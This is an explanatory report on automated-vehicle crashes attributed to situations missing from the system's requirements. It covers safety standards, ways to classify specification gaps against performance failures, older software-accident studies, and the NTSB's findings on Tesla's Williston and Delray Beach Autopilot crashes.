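# Automated driving incidents traced to situations missing from the system's requirements

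## What does it mean for a driving situation to be missing from the requirements?

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving, sometimes with a human driver supervising and sometimes with nobody in the front seat. These cars crash for many reasons. A common explanation in discussions of the best-known cases is that the car met a situation missing from the system's requirements, meaning that nobody had specified how the car should handle it. Examples include a semi-trailer crossing the highway, a pedestrian trapped under the car, a tow truck pulling a pickup at an odd angle, and cones closing off a freeway lane. This explanation reflects an older and much broader thesis, which safety researchers developed from spacecraft and industrial control systems, that most accidents involving software stem from bad requirements.

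### What a requirement is

A requirement is a statement of what a system must or must not do in a given class of situations. For example, an engineer working on an automated car might write that when the signal for the car's lane is steady red, the car must stop before the stop line and wait there until the light turns green. This is a decent requirement because a tester can send the car towards a red light and see whether it stops.

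Now suppose a power cut has put the signal out. The light is neither red nor green, so the requirement does not apply. California law tells human drivers to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, and drivers who have forgotten the rule can copy the car in front. If nothing else in the automated car's requirements covers dead signals, the engineers have left a specification gap, which is a situation where no requirement specifies what the system should do. The car's behavior then depends on whatever the rest of the software happens to produce.

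Gaps in the requirements are easy to confuse with three other problems, all of which can occur at the same junction. Suppose the engineers wrote that the car may proceed at any signal that is not red. This covers the dead signal but allows unsafe behaviour, so it is a wrong requirement. Or suppose a fire engine comes up behind the car while it waits at a red light. One requirement keeps the car at the line and another requires it to clear the way. If no correct rule settles which takes priority, the engineers have a requirements conflict. Or suppose low sun floods the camera, the software misses a lit red light, and the car drives through. The requirement was sound but the system did not meet it, so this is a performance failure. To a witness, the gap, the wrong requirement and the performance failure can look identical, because in each case the car drives through a junction where it should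 have stopped. Only evidence of what the engineers had required can distinguish them.

### How the car drives, and which parts are learned

Most automated driving systems work in stages, each using the output of the one before. Perception software turns the raw output of cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and category such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and speed that make progress along the route, obey traffic rules and keep clear of the predicted movements, and a control layer converts the plan into steering and braking. A mistake in one stage can cause mistakes in later ones. For example, if the perception software puts an object in the wrong category, the prediction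 software may predict the wrong movement, and the planning software may steer the vehicle toward a gap that is about to close.

Robotaxi companies usually add a detailed map and remote assistance. The map is prepared in advance and shows lanes, kerbs, stop lines and signals. Remote staff answer queries from the car or suggest a path, usually without steering the car themselves.

Some parts of this chain are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Perception is learned in almost all systems. Engineers collect images and laser scans, people or other software label what is in them, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Prediction is also mostly learned, from recordings of how road users moved. Planning varies widely between companies. Some planners use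 written rules and numerical penalties, for example for harsh braking or passing close to a cyclist. Others use learned behaviour, and many use a mixture. Some developers, including Tesla, train one large network that turns camera images into driving decisions, so the parts of the chain are no longer separate programs.

No learned component has a full written specification, because engineers use training for tasks where they can supply examples but not a rule. For example, a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 80 metres is short and testable, but nearly all the difficulty lies in defining "pedestrian". Nobody can write a definition in terms of pixel values that includes a child in a dinosaur costume and excludes a poster of a footballer. The component therefore has a few written requirements for what to detect, how far away and how reliably, but very little in writing about particular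 situations.

Training data fills some of that space. Each labelled example acts as a small requirement because it gives the right answer for one scene. For scenes outside the examples, the network generalises, often well, in a way that no engineer wrote down or reviewed. A learned component may therefore handle a situation that appears in no document because the data held enough similar cases, or fail in a situation that a document does cover because the data held too few. Discussions of these crashes often confuse situations missing from the requirements with situations missing from the training data.

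The other partial substitute is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which developers design a driving system. A company that does not know how its car should drive in snow can exclude snow from the ODD, which replaces many difficult requirements with a single requirement not to drive in snow. This is sensible, but it has two weaknesses. First, a person or system has to detect when it starts to snow, which is another requirement and often another task for a learned component. Second, ODDs are coarse, so one that includes San Francisco's city streets by day and night also includes everything that happens on them, even situations no engineer has thought of.

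### Who is driving

A system's requirements depend on how much of the driving it does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) lists the parts of what engineers call the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The list comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International sorts vehicles into automation levels from 0 to 5.

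At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must supervise at all times and take over without being asked. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, are driver assistance. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task within its ODD, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 no human has to be ready, because the system also handles difficulties itself, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4. Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits of an ODD, and remains a goal. Automated driving system (ADS) here means a system that does the whole driving task within its ODD without a human supervising from the seat.

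An automation level describes how the driver and the system share the driving, not how well the system drives, so a Level 2 car may drive very smoothly for hours. The level matters a great deal for missing requirements because designers of a Level 2 system can deliberately leave out a situation and rely on the driver to handle it, while designers of a robotaxi have no driver to rely on. A deliberate omission from a Level 2 system is a design decision, whether or not it is a wise one.

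### Faults, and harm with nothing broken

Two international standards cover different parts of these systems' safety. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a failed sensor, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programming error that makes the software deviate from its intended function. Its subject is "functional safety", the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard rests on the assumption that the intended function is safe if it works.

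A car that has to interpret its surroundings may misread the scene or make a decision that no human around it expects, even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases. ISO published it in 2022 to replace a preliminary version from 2019, and extended it to every level of driving automation. The introduction gives three examples of causes: a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or conditions, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. It describes these as especially important for systems that use machine learning.

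ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a shortcoming in what the engineers asked for, including gaps and wrong requirements. A performance insufficiency is a shortcoming in what the system can do. Because ISO 21448 covers both kinds, the fact that nothing broke in a crash proves only that ISO 26262 is the wrong standard to apply. It doesn't prove that a requirement was missing, although commentators sometimes treat it as proof.

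An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific feature of a scene, activates it. In ISO's example, a Level 2 car has a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. One condition sends the car on a wrong path, and another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver has stopped watching. Harm requires both conditions to occur while the driver is inattentive. Accidents like this have several causes, so anyone who names only one has chosen which to report.

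Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard also classifies scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. In the traffic signal example, a red light in clear weather is known and safe. Low sun behind the signal is known and unsafe once testers have found that the camera performs poorly there. The dead signal is unknown and unsafe for a team that never considered power cuts. Countless scenes that nobody has thought of, but that the car would handle without trouble, are unknown and safe. Ansys, which sells simulation software, puts the priority on discovering unknown hazardous scenarios so that engineers can address them.

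Developers can never finish that search, and the standard does not require them to. According to *Automotive Industry Insights* from ASAM, an industry association for automotive standards, a developer must show that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. The standard's 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after customers begin using the function, which covers activities such as monitoring incidents in the field. However, a team can know about a hazard and still write no requirement for it, so "unknown" does not mean the same as "unspecified".

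### The older accident studies

The thesis that flawed requirements cause most software accidents long predates the automated driving incidents in this report. Its supporters often cite *Out of Control*, a booklet on control system failures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press notice of the second edition, HSE analysed 34 incidents and assigned each a primary cause. Inadequate specification was the largest group, but at 44%, or about 15 incidents, it accounted for less than half. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

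The incidents are also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the incident analysis from its 1995 first edition unchanged. Its stated purpose is to raise awareness through case studies in which somebody could have prevented an obvious defect. Cases chosen this way are useful for teaching but may not be representative of incidents in general.

A second piece of support comes from *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), which studied 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. None of the 209 caused an accident, because engineers caught them during integration and system testing.

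For each safety-related error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely. The most common problem in the programs was software that did not follow its functional requirements (52% of the errors on Voyager, 47% on Galileo). These faults arose mainly because people had failed to recognise or understand the requirements, while faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors that concerned the recognition of requirements. This figure is often repeated without that qualification, but it is a share of one group of errors, not of all software errors or all accidents.

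Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the thesis its best-known form. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses from the late 1990s, including the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, and cites Lutz's study as hard data. She wrote that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do, so the software behaved unsafely even though it did what its designers intended.

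Her account of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how such an omission can cause an accident. Sensors in the lander's legs detected touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. The sensors also gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded, high above the ground. Some of the engineers knew this. A general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals existed, but the software requirements did not describe this particular case, so the software's designers made no allowance for it. In the most likely reconstruction, the software took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines at 40 metres, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. Leveson connects such omissions with the industry's habit of writing specifications that describe normal operation well, say little about abnormal conditions, and rarely state what the software must not do.

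Her later statements vary in strength. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, reported that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she had seen over 40 years came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, wrote more cautiously that in many such accidents, perhaps most, the software did exactly what its specification required. The 2020 column relies on her long experience of reading accident reports; it describes three cases as illustrations and does not tally the rest. "Flawed" also covers more than "missing", since a requirement can be present and wrong. The software in the spacecraft studies was written by hand, so it is unclear how well the thesis applies to a car whose perception comes from training.

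Even in careful projects, developers also discover some requirements late. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observed that developers of complicated embedded systems continue to discover requirements during and after deployment. Spacecraft developers make these discoveries mostly inside an agency, but public records document some of the discoveries about cars on American roads.

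### Recall filings as evidence

Much of that trail consists of recall filings. When a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days under US federal rules to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. NHTSA publishes the report, which gives the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, a chronology of the events that led to the company's decision, and the remedy. A robotaxi recall usually involves a software update, which the company may have installed across the fleet before the public sees the filing.

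The manufacturer writes the report, even when NHTSA has opened an investigation and pressed the company to act. A filing is therefore good evidence of what the company told the government on a given date and of what it changed, but weaker evidence of why the car behaved as it did. The company chooses the facts and the wording with lawyers available and lawsuits often pending, and it has no duty to publish its internal requirements. "Defect" is also a legal category. A company can state that the software "may" fail to respond properly to some object without revealing whether engineers had never considered the object or had built a detector that missed it.

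Reports from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can be more detailed. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Its staff can demand documents and interview engineers, and the board publishes its own finding of probable cause. But it investigates only a small number of automated-driving crashes, so for many of the others the manufacturer's account is the most detailed one available.

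## How can a missing requirement be told apart from a failure to perform?

Notation makes the four explanations for a bad outcome at the junction more exact. Let s be a situation, R(s) the set of behaviours that the developer's requirements accept in s, and b what the car did. At a steady red light, R(s) contains every way of braking, gentle or firm, that stops the car before the line.

- Specification gap: R(s) is undefined. The car still does something, but no requirement accepts or rejects it.
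- Wrong requirement: R(s) is defined but accepts unsafe behaviour, and b is an example of it.
- Requirements conflict: two requirements apply, their acceptable sets R1(s) and R2(s) have no behaviour in common, and no correct rule settles which comes first.
- Performance failure: everything in R(s) is safe, and b lies outside it.

"Safe" has to be defined independently of the requirements R, or no requirement could be wrong. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) report one possible standard in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*. Under the UN's type-approval rules, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds the risk from a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

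An undefined R(s) also differs from an R(s) that accepts every behaviour. In the second case, somebody considered the situation and decided that any behaviour would do. If they were mistaken, the requirement exists but is wrong.

Whether two requirements conflict depends on the details of the scene. When a fire engine comes up behind a car at a red light, the car may have room to edge aside without crossing the line and so satisfy both requirements. Conflicts can also be hard to spot afterwards. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, endorse the argument that a planner that weighs risks always recommends some action, whereas a set of rules may only expose a contradiction. Always having a recommended action is an advantage on the road, but an investigator may find only an ordinary decision in the log, with no sign that two requirements conflicted.

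Two more labels are useful, although neither replaces the four cases. One is use outside the ODD. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) calls failures outside the intended ODD "spurious" and excludes them from its analysis of requirements. Excluding them is reasonable for an unrealistic scene in a simulator, and perhaps for driver assistance that a human has switched on where the manual forbids it, but not for a robotaxi. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a car with no driver must enforce its own ODD, by refusing some trips and by responding acceptably when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside. Knowing that a failure happened outside the ODD therefore doesn't establish its cause, because the requirement to enforce the ODD may be missing, wrong or unmet.

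The other label is a defect introduced by an update, where one software version handled situation s acceptably and the next did not. This label shows when the problem arose, but not whether a requirement was missing or the system failed to perform. Engineers may have changed a rule, or retraining may have changed a network's behaviour in scenes that nobody meant to affect. When Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted a pedestrian detector so that it missed fewer children, their simulated car braked more often when it didn't need to.

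Performance failures are harder to define for learned components, because the requirements on them are often rates. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that safety assurance will need statistical arguments about residual failure rates. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 100,000, and the car hits the one it misses. The detector has met its requirement, but the car has broken the requirement not to hit pedestrians. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds that one missed camera frame rarely matters, since the car can brake harder a moment later. The harm comes from a long run of misses as the car approaches, so the paper proposes requirements that limit how often such runs occur.

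### How the terms map onto ISO 21448

ISO 21448's term "insufficiency of specification" covers gaps and wrong requirements, and presumably conflicts as well. The 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives two examples: a car that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in the specification. A note extends the term to requirements that engineers derive from later safety analyses, even if their company does not call these "the specification".

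A "performance insufficiency" is narrower than a performance failure. A broken cable or a coding error can also push b outside R(s), but ISO 21448 leaves such faults to ISO 26262. A "triggering condition" can activate either a performance insufficiency or an insufficiency of specification, so finding the condition doesn't show which one was involved.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the standard's definitions are circular. The standard explains both insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and its diagrams show hazardous behaviour as the product of insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They propose starting from harm and defining the other terms from it. They also object that the standard treats "intended" functionality as a synonym for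 specified functionality, although what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025, so the wording may change.

Published examples show that the same weakness can fall into either category. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) lists the limited range of a front radar as a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima list a detection range that is inadequate for the ODD as an insufficiency of specification. Both classifications can be right, depending on what the engineers specified. A sensor with a range of 80 metres underperforms if they asked for 150, but if they asked for only 80 and the road requires 150, the specification is inadequate. The phrase "beyond detection range" in a crash report could describe either case.

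### A mattress falls from a van

The boundary between a missing requirement and a failure to perform also moves when the engineering facts are certain. In a hypothetical case, an automated car is on a freeway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), two seconds behind a van, when a mattress slides off the van's roof and lands in the lane. The perception software tracks the mattress and labels it soft debris. The car slows a little and drives over the mattress, which jams under the front axle and leaves the car stranded across two lanes. Investigators have every log and document, and they agree on all the facts.

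The first investigator finds "do not hit objects" among the car's safety goals. A mattress is an object and the car hit it, so this is a performance failure.

The second finds a rule further down that the car should drive over soft debris at reduced speed. The rule exists because cars that brake hard for plastic bags get hit from behind. A mattress is soft and the car followed the rule, so the requirement was wrong.

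The third describes the event as a soft object falling from a moving vehicle and looks for a requirement to respond to falling soft objects. The engineers wrote rules for debris lying in the road and for other moving road users, but none for a load that has come off a vehicle and is still in the air, so R(s) is undefined and the requirement is missing.

All three lines of evidence can come from the same documents. The investigators disagree only about how finely to describe the situation before looking it up. A formula from requirements engineering helps to explain why. Bennaceur and colleagues, following Zave and Jackson, write D, S ⊨ R: given assumptions D about the world, a specification S of what the machine does should guarantee the requirement R, which is what people want to be true on the road. (R here is a statement about the world, whereas R(s) above was a set of behaviours.) The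 guarantee fails in the mattress case, but the formula doesn't identify which part was at fault. D may have wrongly included the assumption that loads stay on vehicles, R may have been too vague, or S may have been a poor way of achieving R.

The planner's rules belong to S because they are how the system meets its safety goals. Someone reading the goals will therefore usually see a gap in the rules as a performance failure.

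Counting causes is seriously complicated by the fact that the number of gaps depends on how detailed a requirement is expected to be. If the requirement is simply to drive safely, it covers every situation and there are no gaps. If a requirement must describe the exact event, such as a mattress falling from a white van, every crash counts as a gap. An analyst with 100 crashes can therefore report any number of gaps from 0 to 100 without misstating a fact. HSE attributed 44% of incidents to inadequate specification, and that figure also depends on the level of detail chosen.

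People also have reasons to prefer one level of detail. A detailed description suits a manufacturer because it makes an event sound unforeseeable, whereas a coarse one makes it sound like incompetence. Koopman and Widen write that a robotaxi company tried to portray the dragging of a pedestrian as an unforeseeable freak event. They describe the same event as the car moving off without first locating a person it had just struck.

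### What published studies count

Most studies of automated-driving failures avoid this question by sorting incidents by observable features. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 322 Californian crashes by how the vehicles were moving beforehand. Its mapping rules identified 24 types with 98.1% accuracy, which is possible because crash reports usually record which vehicle was turning and which was stopped. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) groups more than 2,500 NHTSA crash records by circumstances such as lighting, road surface and speed. The fields it describes do not include what the system was supposed to do.

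Other researchers have studied disengagements, the moments when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) uses three main categories: human factors, the vehicle's system and the environment. It divides the system category into components such as perception, planning and control. The mattress case could go under planning or environment, but there is no separate category for a missing rule.

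Results from this literature are hard to combine. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study in which "planning discrepancy", a category that includes poor localisation, accounted for 41% of disengagements. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found no perception, hardware or software problem behind any of 41 disengagements that accompanied crashes. It attributed 46% to the operator's precaution and 39% to a reckless road user nearby. These figures don't contradict each other, because the samples differ. But California prescribes no uniform terms for causes, so the second study had to build its categories by interpreting companies' descriptions. Its "precaution" category explains why the operator acted, but not what the car was about to do.

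*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined software repairs and identified 1,331 instances of root causes in two driving systems. Engineers most often corrected the algorithms for evasive action, at 11%. This shows where they edited the code, but an edit could either fill a gap in the requirements or correct a faulty implementation. Symptoms are no better guide, because defects of the same class can produce different ones. In the 12 heavy-vehicle incidents that *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) analyses, two defects of one class stalled the vehicle, while a third defect of that class bypassed a safety interlock against rollover.

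The closest match to the four-way classification comes from outside driving. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes AI coding agents that write a specification of an existing program and then rebuild the program from it. The researchers sampled 50 test failures and compared the failed test, the specification file and the code. In 52% of cases the specification was correct and complete and the code departed from it. Other categories covered behaviour missing from the specification and behaviour it described wrongly. The level of description is much less of a problem here because the researchers had a single specification file and an original program that showed the correct behaviour, and crash investigators rarely have either.

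No published study appears to have measured how often independent raters agree on whether a driving incident came from a missing requirement or a failure to perform. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) classified crashes by consensus after discussion, a method that doesn't show how much the raters disagreed at first.

Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that missing requirements are hard to tell apart reliably from failures to perform. *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (2025) compared how experts and computer models labelled 100 crashes, which were harder to label than usual because all were suspected misclassifications. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was at most 0.461 and was close to zero for some pairs. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents.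 They matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk but only 67.3% on the failure mode, where the categories are more alike, as missing requirements and performance failures also are.

When an incident has several causes, the choice of which one to count it under is also arbitrary. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of outages in systems that run AI models, assigned each such incident to the cause that came first in the written summary. This rule is explicit, but it makes the counts depend on how each summary's writer ordered the causes.

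### Fixing the level by what the developer had written

One way to set the level is to use the developer's documents as they stood the day before the event. The investigator looks for the most specific requirement that covers the situation, asks whether it was safe, and then checks whether the car met it. In the mattress case, that requirement is the rule about soft debris, and the investigator would conclude that the rule was wrong.

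This test needs a minimum standard for what counts as a requirement, because otherwise it favours companies that write vague ones. A company whose only requirement was "do not hit objects" would never have a missing requirement. But no car could meet that requirement literally, since cars routinely hit leaves, insects and plastic bags. The car behind the van could not have met it by braking alone either. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 80 metres to stop, and it had 60. A sensible standard is that a tester could build a pass-or-fail test from the requirement without making further decisions about what it means. The soft-debris rule meets this standard if somebody has defined "soft", but "do not hit objects" does not.

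Learned components make it harder to tell what was required. If image labellers are instructed to mark anything larger than a shoebox as debris, that instruction looks like a derived requirement as ISO's draft uses the term. It is harder to say whether a few dozen mattresses labelled without any such instruction amount to a requirement. Salem and colleagues want developers to keep a log of identified hazards and the status of each, but an entry reading "shed loads, unresolved" would leave R(s) undefined.

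The largest difficulty is access, since companies seldom publish their requirements.

### Fixing it by whether the requirement would have helped

A second test is to ask whether the event would still have happened if the supposedly missing requirement had been added and the sensors, networks and computers had stayed the same. In the story above, the perception software tracked the mattress, so a rule to brake early and change lanes for falling loads might have prevented the collision, which points to a missing requirement. If the perception software had never reported the mattress, the planner could not have applied the new rule, and the cause would be a performance failure.

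Researchers have built tools for questions like this. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses counterfactual analysis in simulation to trace a violation to a component or a message between components, and reports perfect accuracy on a benchmark of real bugs. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) presents a tool for finding out what a car's decision logic would have done if the facts had been different, for example if a roadside system had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist.

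*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) represents each element of the crash scene as a variable, 1 if present and 0 if absent. Starting from an empty track, the method looks for a minimal set of elements that is enough to reproduce the failure. That set might be the mattress alone, or the mattress and low sun together. By varying scenes, messages and facts, these tools can show that the planner made the bad decision, but somebody still has to judge whether a requirement covered it.

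The test misleads when the driving system is fully learned. Adding a sentence to the requirements document doesn't change how such a system drives until engineers turn that sentence into data and retrain the network, and retraining replaces the component that the test was meant to hold constant. Applied strictly, the test would therefore class every failure of such a system as a performance failure.

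In systems with separate planning rules, the counterfactual test can point to a missing requirement almost everywhere. Bennaceur and colleagues simulated a car whose detector failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, so the car hit every child in the baseline runs. Without changing the detector, they added a rule to begin braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell to 2 in 25 runs. By the counterfactual test, the cause was a missing requirement about uncertainty, even though the detector was poor at detecting children. Some cautious rule, such as a 10 km/h speed limit, would prevent nearly any crash. The added requirement therefore has to be one the developer could accept across the whole ODD, because excessive caution sacrifices mobility, as Nolte and colleagues note.

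### Fixing it by what the remedy changed

A third test is to check how the company fixed the problem. Outsiders most often have to rely on this test, because recall filings describe the remedy. An added rule suggests that a requirement was missing, while an improved detector suggests that the system failed to perform.

The remedy is weak evidence of whether a requirement was missing when the component is learned. Suppose a network fails to detect a mattress with a floral cover. Perhaps nobody at the company had ever thought about mattresses, or perhaps the company had a clear requirement to detect them and the network missed this one because of its cover. In either case, the engineers would collect images of mattresses, label them and retrain the network, and a filing could describe the remedy in the same words.

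The simulated children show the reverse problem, where one failure has several remedies. Besides the cautious braking rule, Bennaceur and colleagues tried retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, which cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures had almost no effect. They also added explicit visibility limits and thresholds for confidence and delay to the requirements. A company could have chosen any of these remedies, and an outsider reading its filing would have inferred a different cause each time. The experiment was small, with one detector and at most a few dozen runs per condition, but one example is enough to show that a failure can have several remedies.

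Companies also choose remedies for their speed and cost. Keeping cars off freeways would, within hours, stop them from encountering mattresses at 108 km/h, whether the cause was a missing requirement or a failure to perform. Rolling back an update shows that the new version was worse, but not whether engineers had changed a rule or a network.

These weaknesses suggest an order of preference for the evidence. Documents dated before the event are best, provided the requirement was specific enough to test. A published reconstruction of the perception software's output and the planner's response to it is second best, because it supports a counterfactual judgement even without access to the code. The remedy should at most help decide between explanations that the other evidence supports equally. Where the remedy is the only evidence, as it is for many robotaxi recalls, the cause should be recorded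 as undetermined.

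## Why did Tesla's driver assistance fail to stop for trailers crossing the road?

Two Tesla drivers using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, died in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, when their cars drove under semi-trailers crossing the highway. Neither car braked. Carmakers knew that the automatic braking of the time did not handle crossing vehicles, and Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways. The documents therefore don't support the view, common among commentators, that the engineers had not imagined this situation. The NTSB investigated both crashes and found a missing requirement about where Autopilot could run.

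### Williston, May 2016

The first crash happened on a clear, dry afternoon on US Highway 27A, west of Williston. The highway has two lanes each way and a wide median, but traffic can cross it at junctions and private driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof.

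NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data. Autopilot combined cruise control that slowed for vehicles ahead with automatic steering within the lane. The driver set the speed to 74 mph just under two minutes before the crash and did nothing after that. The data contain no sign that the car detected the truck as either a moving vehicle or a stationary object. The car did not slow down, warn the driver or apply the emergency brakes, although all these functions were switched on.

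An attentive driver had time to react. The road was visible for about 345 metres before the junction, which gave both drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. But Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and he always responded before the second, louder chime. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.

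The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

The second crash happened just before dawn on US 441 in Delray Beach. This highway also has two lanes each way and a median, and 34 roads and driveways join it within five miles. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then crossed the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone and lost its roof in the same way.

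The driver knew the road from his daily commute. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), he switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and the steering function 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, Autopilot gave its first warning only after about 25 seconds without force on the wheel, so the driver got none.

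In this crash, the sensors registered something, but Tesla told investigators that the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or threat, and that its output never matched the radar's. The emergency braking system could brake only if the two agreed. Tesla also said that it had not designed the collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

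The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

### Why automatic braking left out crossing vehicles

Engineers developed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, which are common and comparatively easy for sensors to handle. The vehicle ahead is in the same lane, its rear faces the camera, and it usually stays in view for some time.

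A trailer crossing the road is harder for both radar and cameras to identify as an obstacle. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching along the line of sight. A truck moving sideways approaches at almost exactly the car's own speed, as do bridges, overhead signs and other stationary objects. Designers commonly discounted such echoes unless the camera confirmed an obstacle, because a car that brakes hard for an overhead sign may cause a crash behind it. To confirm a trailer, the camera software had to recognise its long flat side with open space beneath it.

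The car probably had enough time to brake, and the difficulty was in recognising the truck reliably. At Delray Beach the car hit the truck roughly 13 metres behind its front bumper. At 11 mph the truck needed about 2.6 seconds to travel that far, so the car was some 80 metres away when the truck entered the lane. With a half-second delay and firm braking (7 metres per second squared), the car would have needed about 83 metres to stop. These figures are rough and assume that the truck kept a steady speed, but they suggest that a system reacting as the truck entered the lane could have removed nearly all of the car's speed.

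NHTSA examined this limitation after Williston, in an inquiry that ran from June 2016 to January 2017. It asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it to brake for crossing-path collisions in cars up to model year 2016. On a test track, a Model S avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to vehicles crossing or turning across its path. An earlier NHTSA research project, which began in 2007, identified eight types of collision between vehicles for testing automatic braking but could not validate tests for the two that most resemble Williston.

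NHTSA closed the inquiry without identifying any defect in design or performance, or any incident in which the systems had not performed as designed. The agency also considered inattentive drivers, and wrote that Tesla had evaluated the potential for misuse and appeared to have addressed the unreasonable risk, in a passage Crowe quoted in The Robot Report. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, as Green Car Reports noted. The findings do establish that cross traffic was a known exclusion throughout the industry.

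### The requirement the NTSB wanted

The NTSB accepted that Autopilot could not handle crossing vehicles, but objected that Tesla relied on drivers to keep the system away from them. The manual described the intended roads, but drivers could turn Autopilot on wherever the software detected adequate lane markings. In the NTSB's view, a system with a limited operational design domain should itself prevent use outside that domain.

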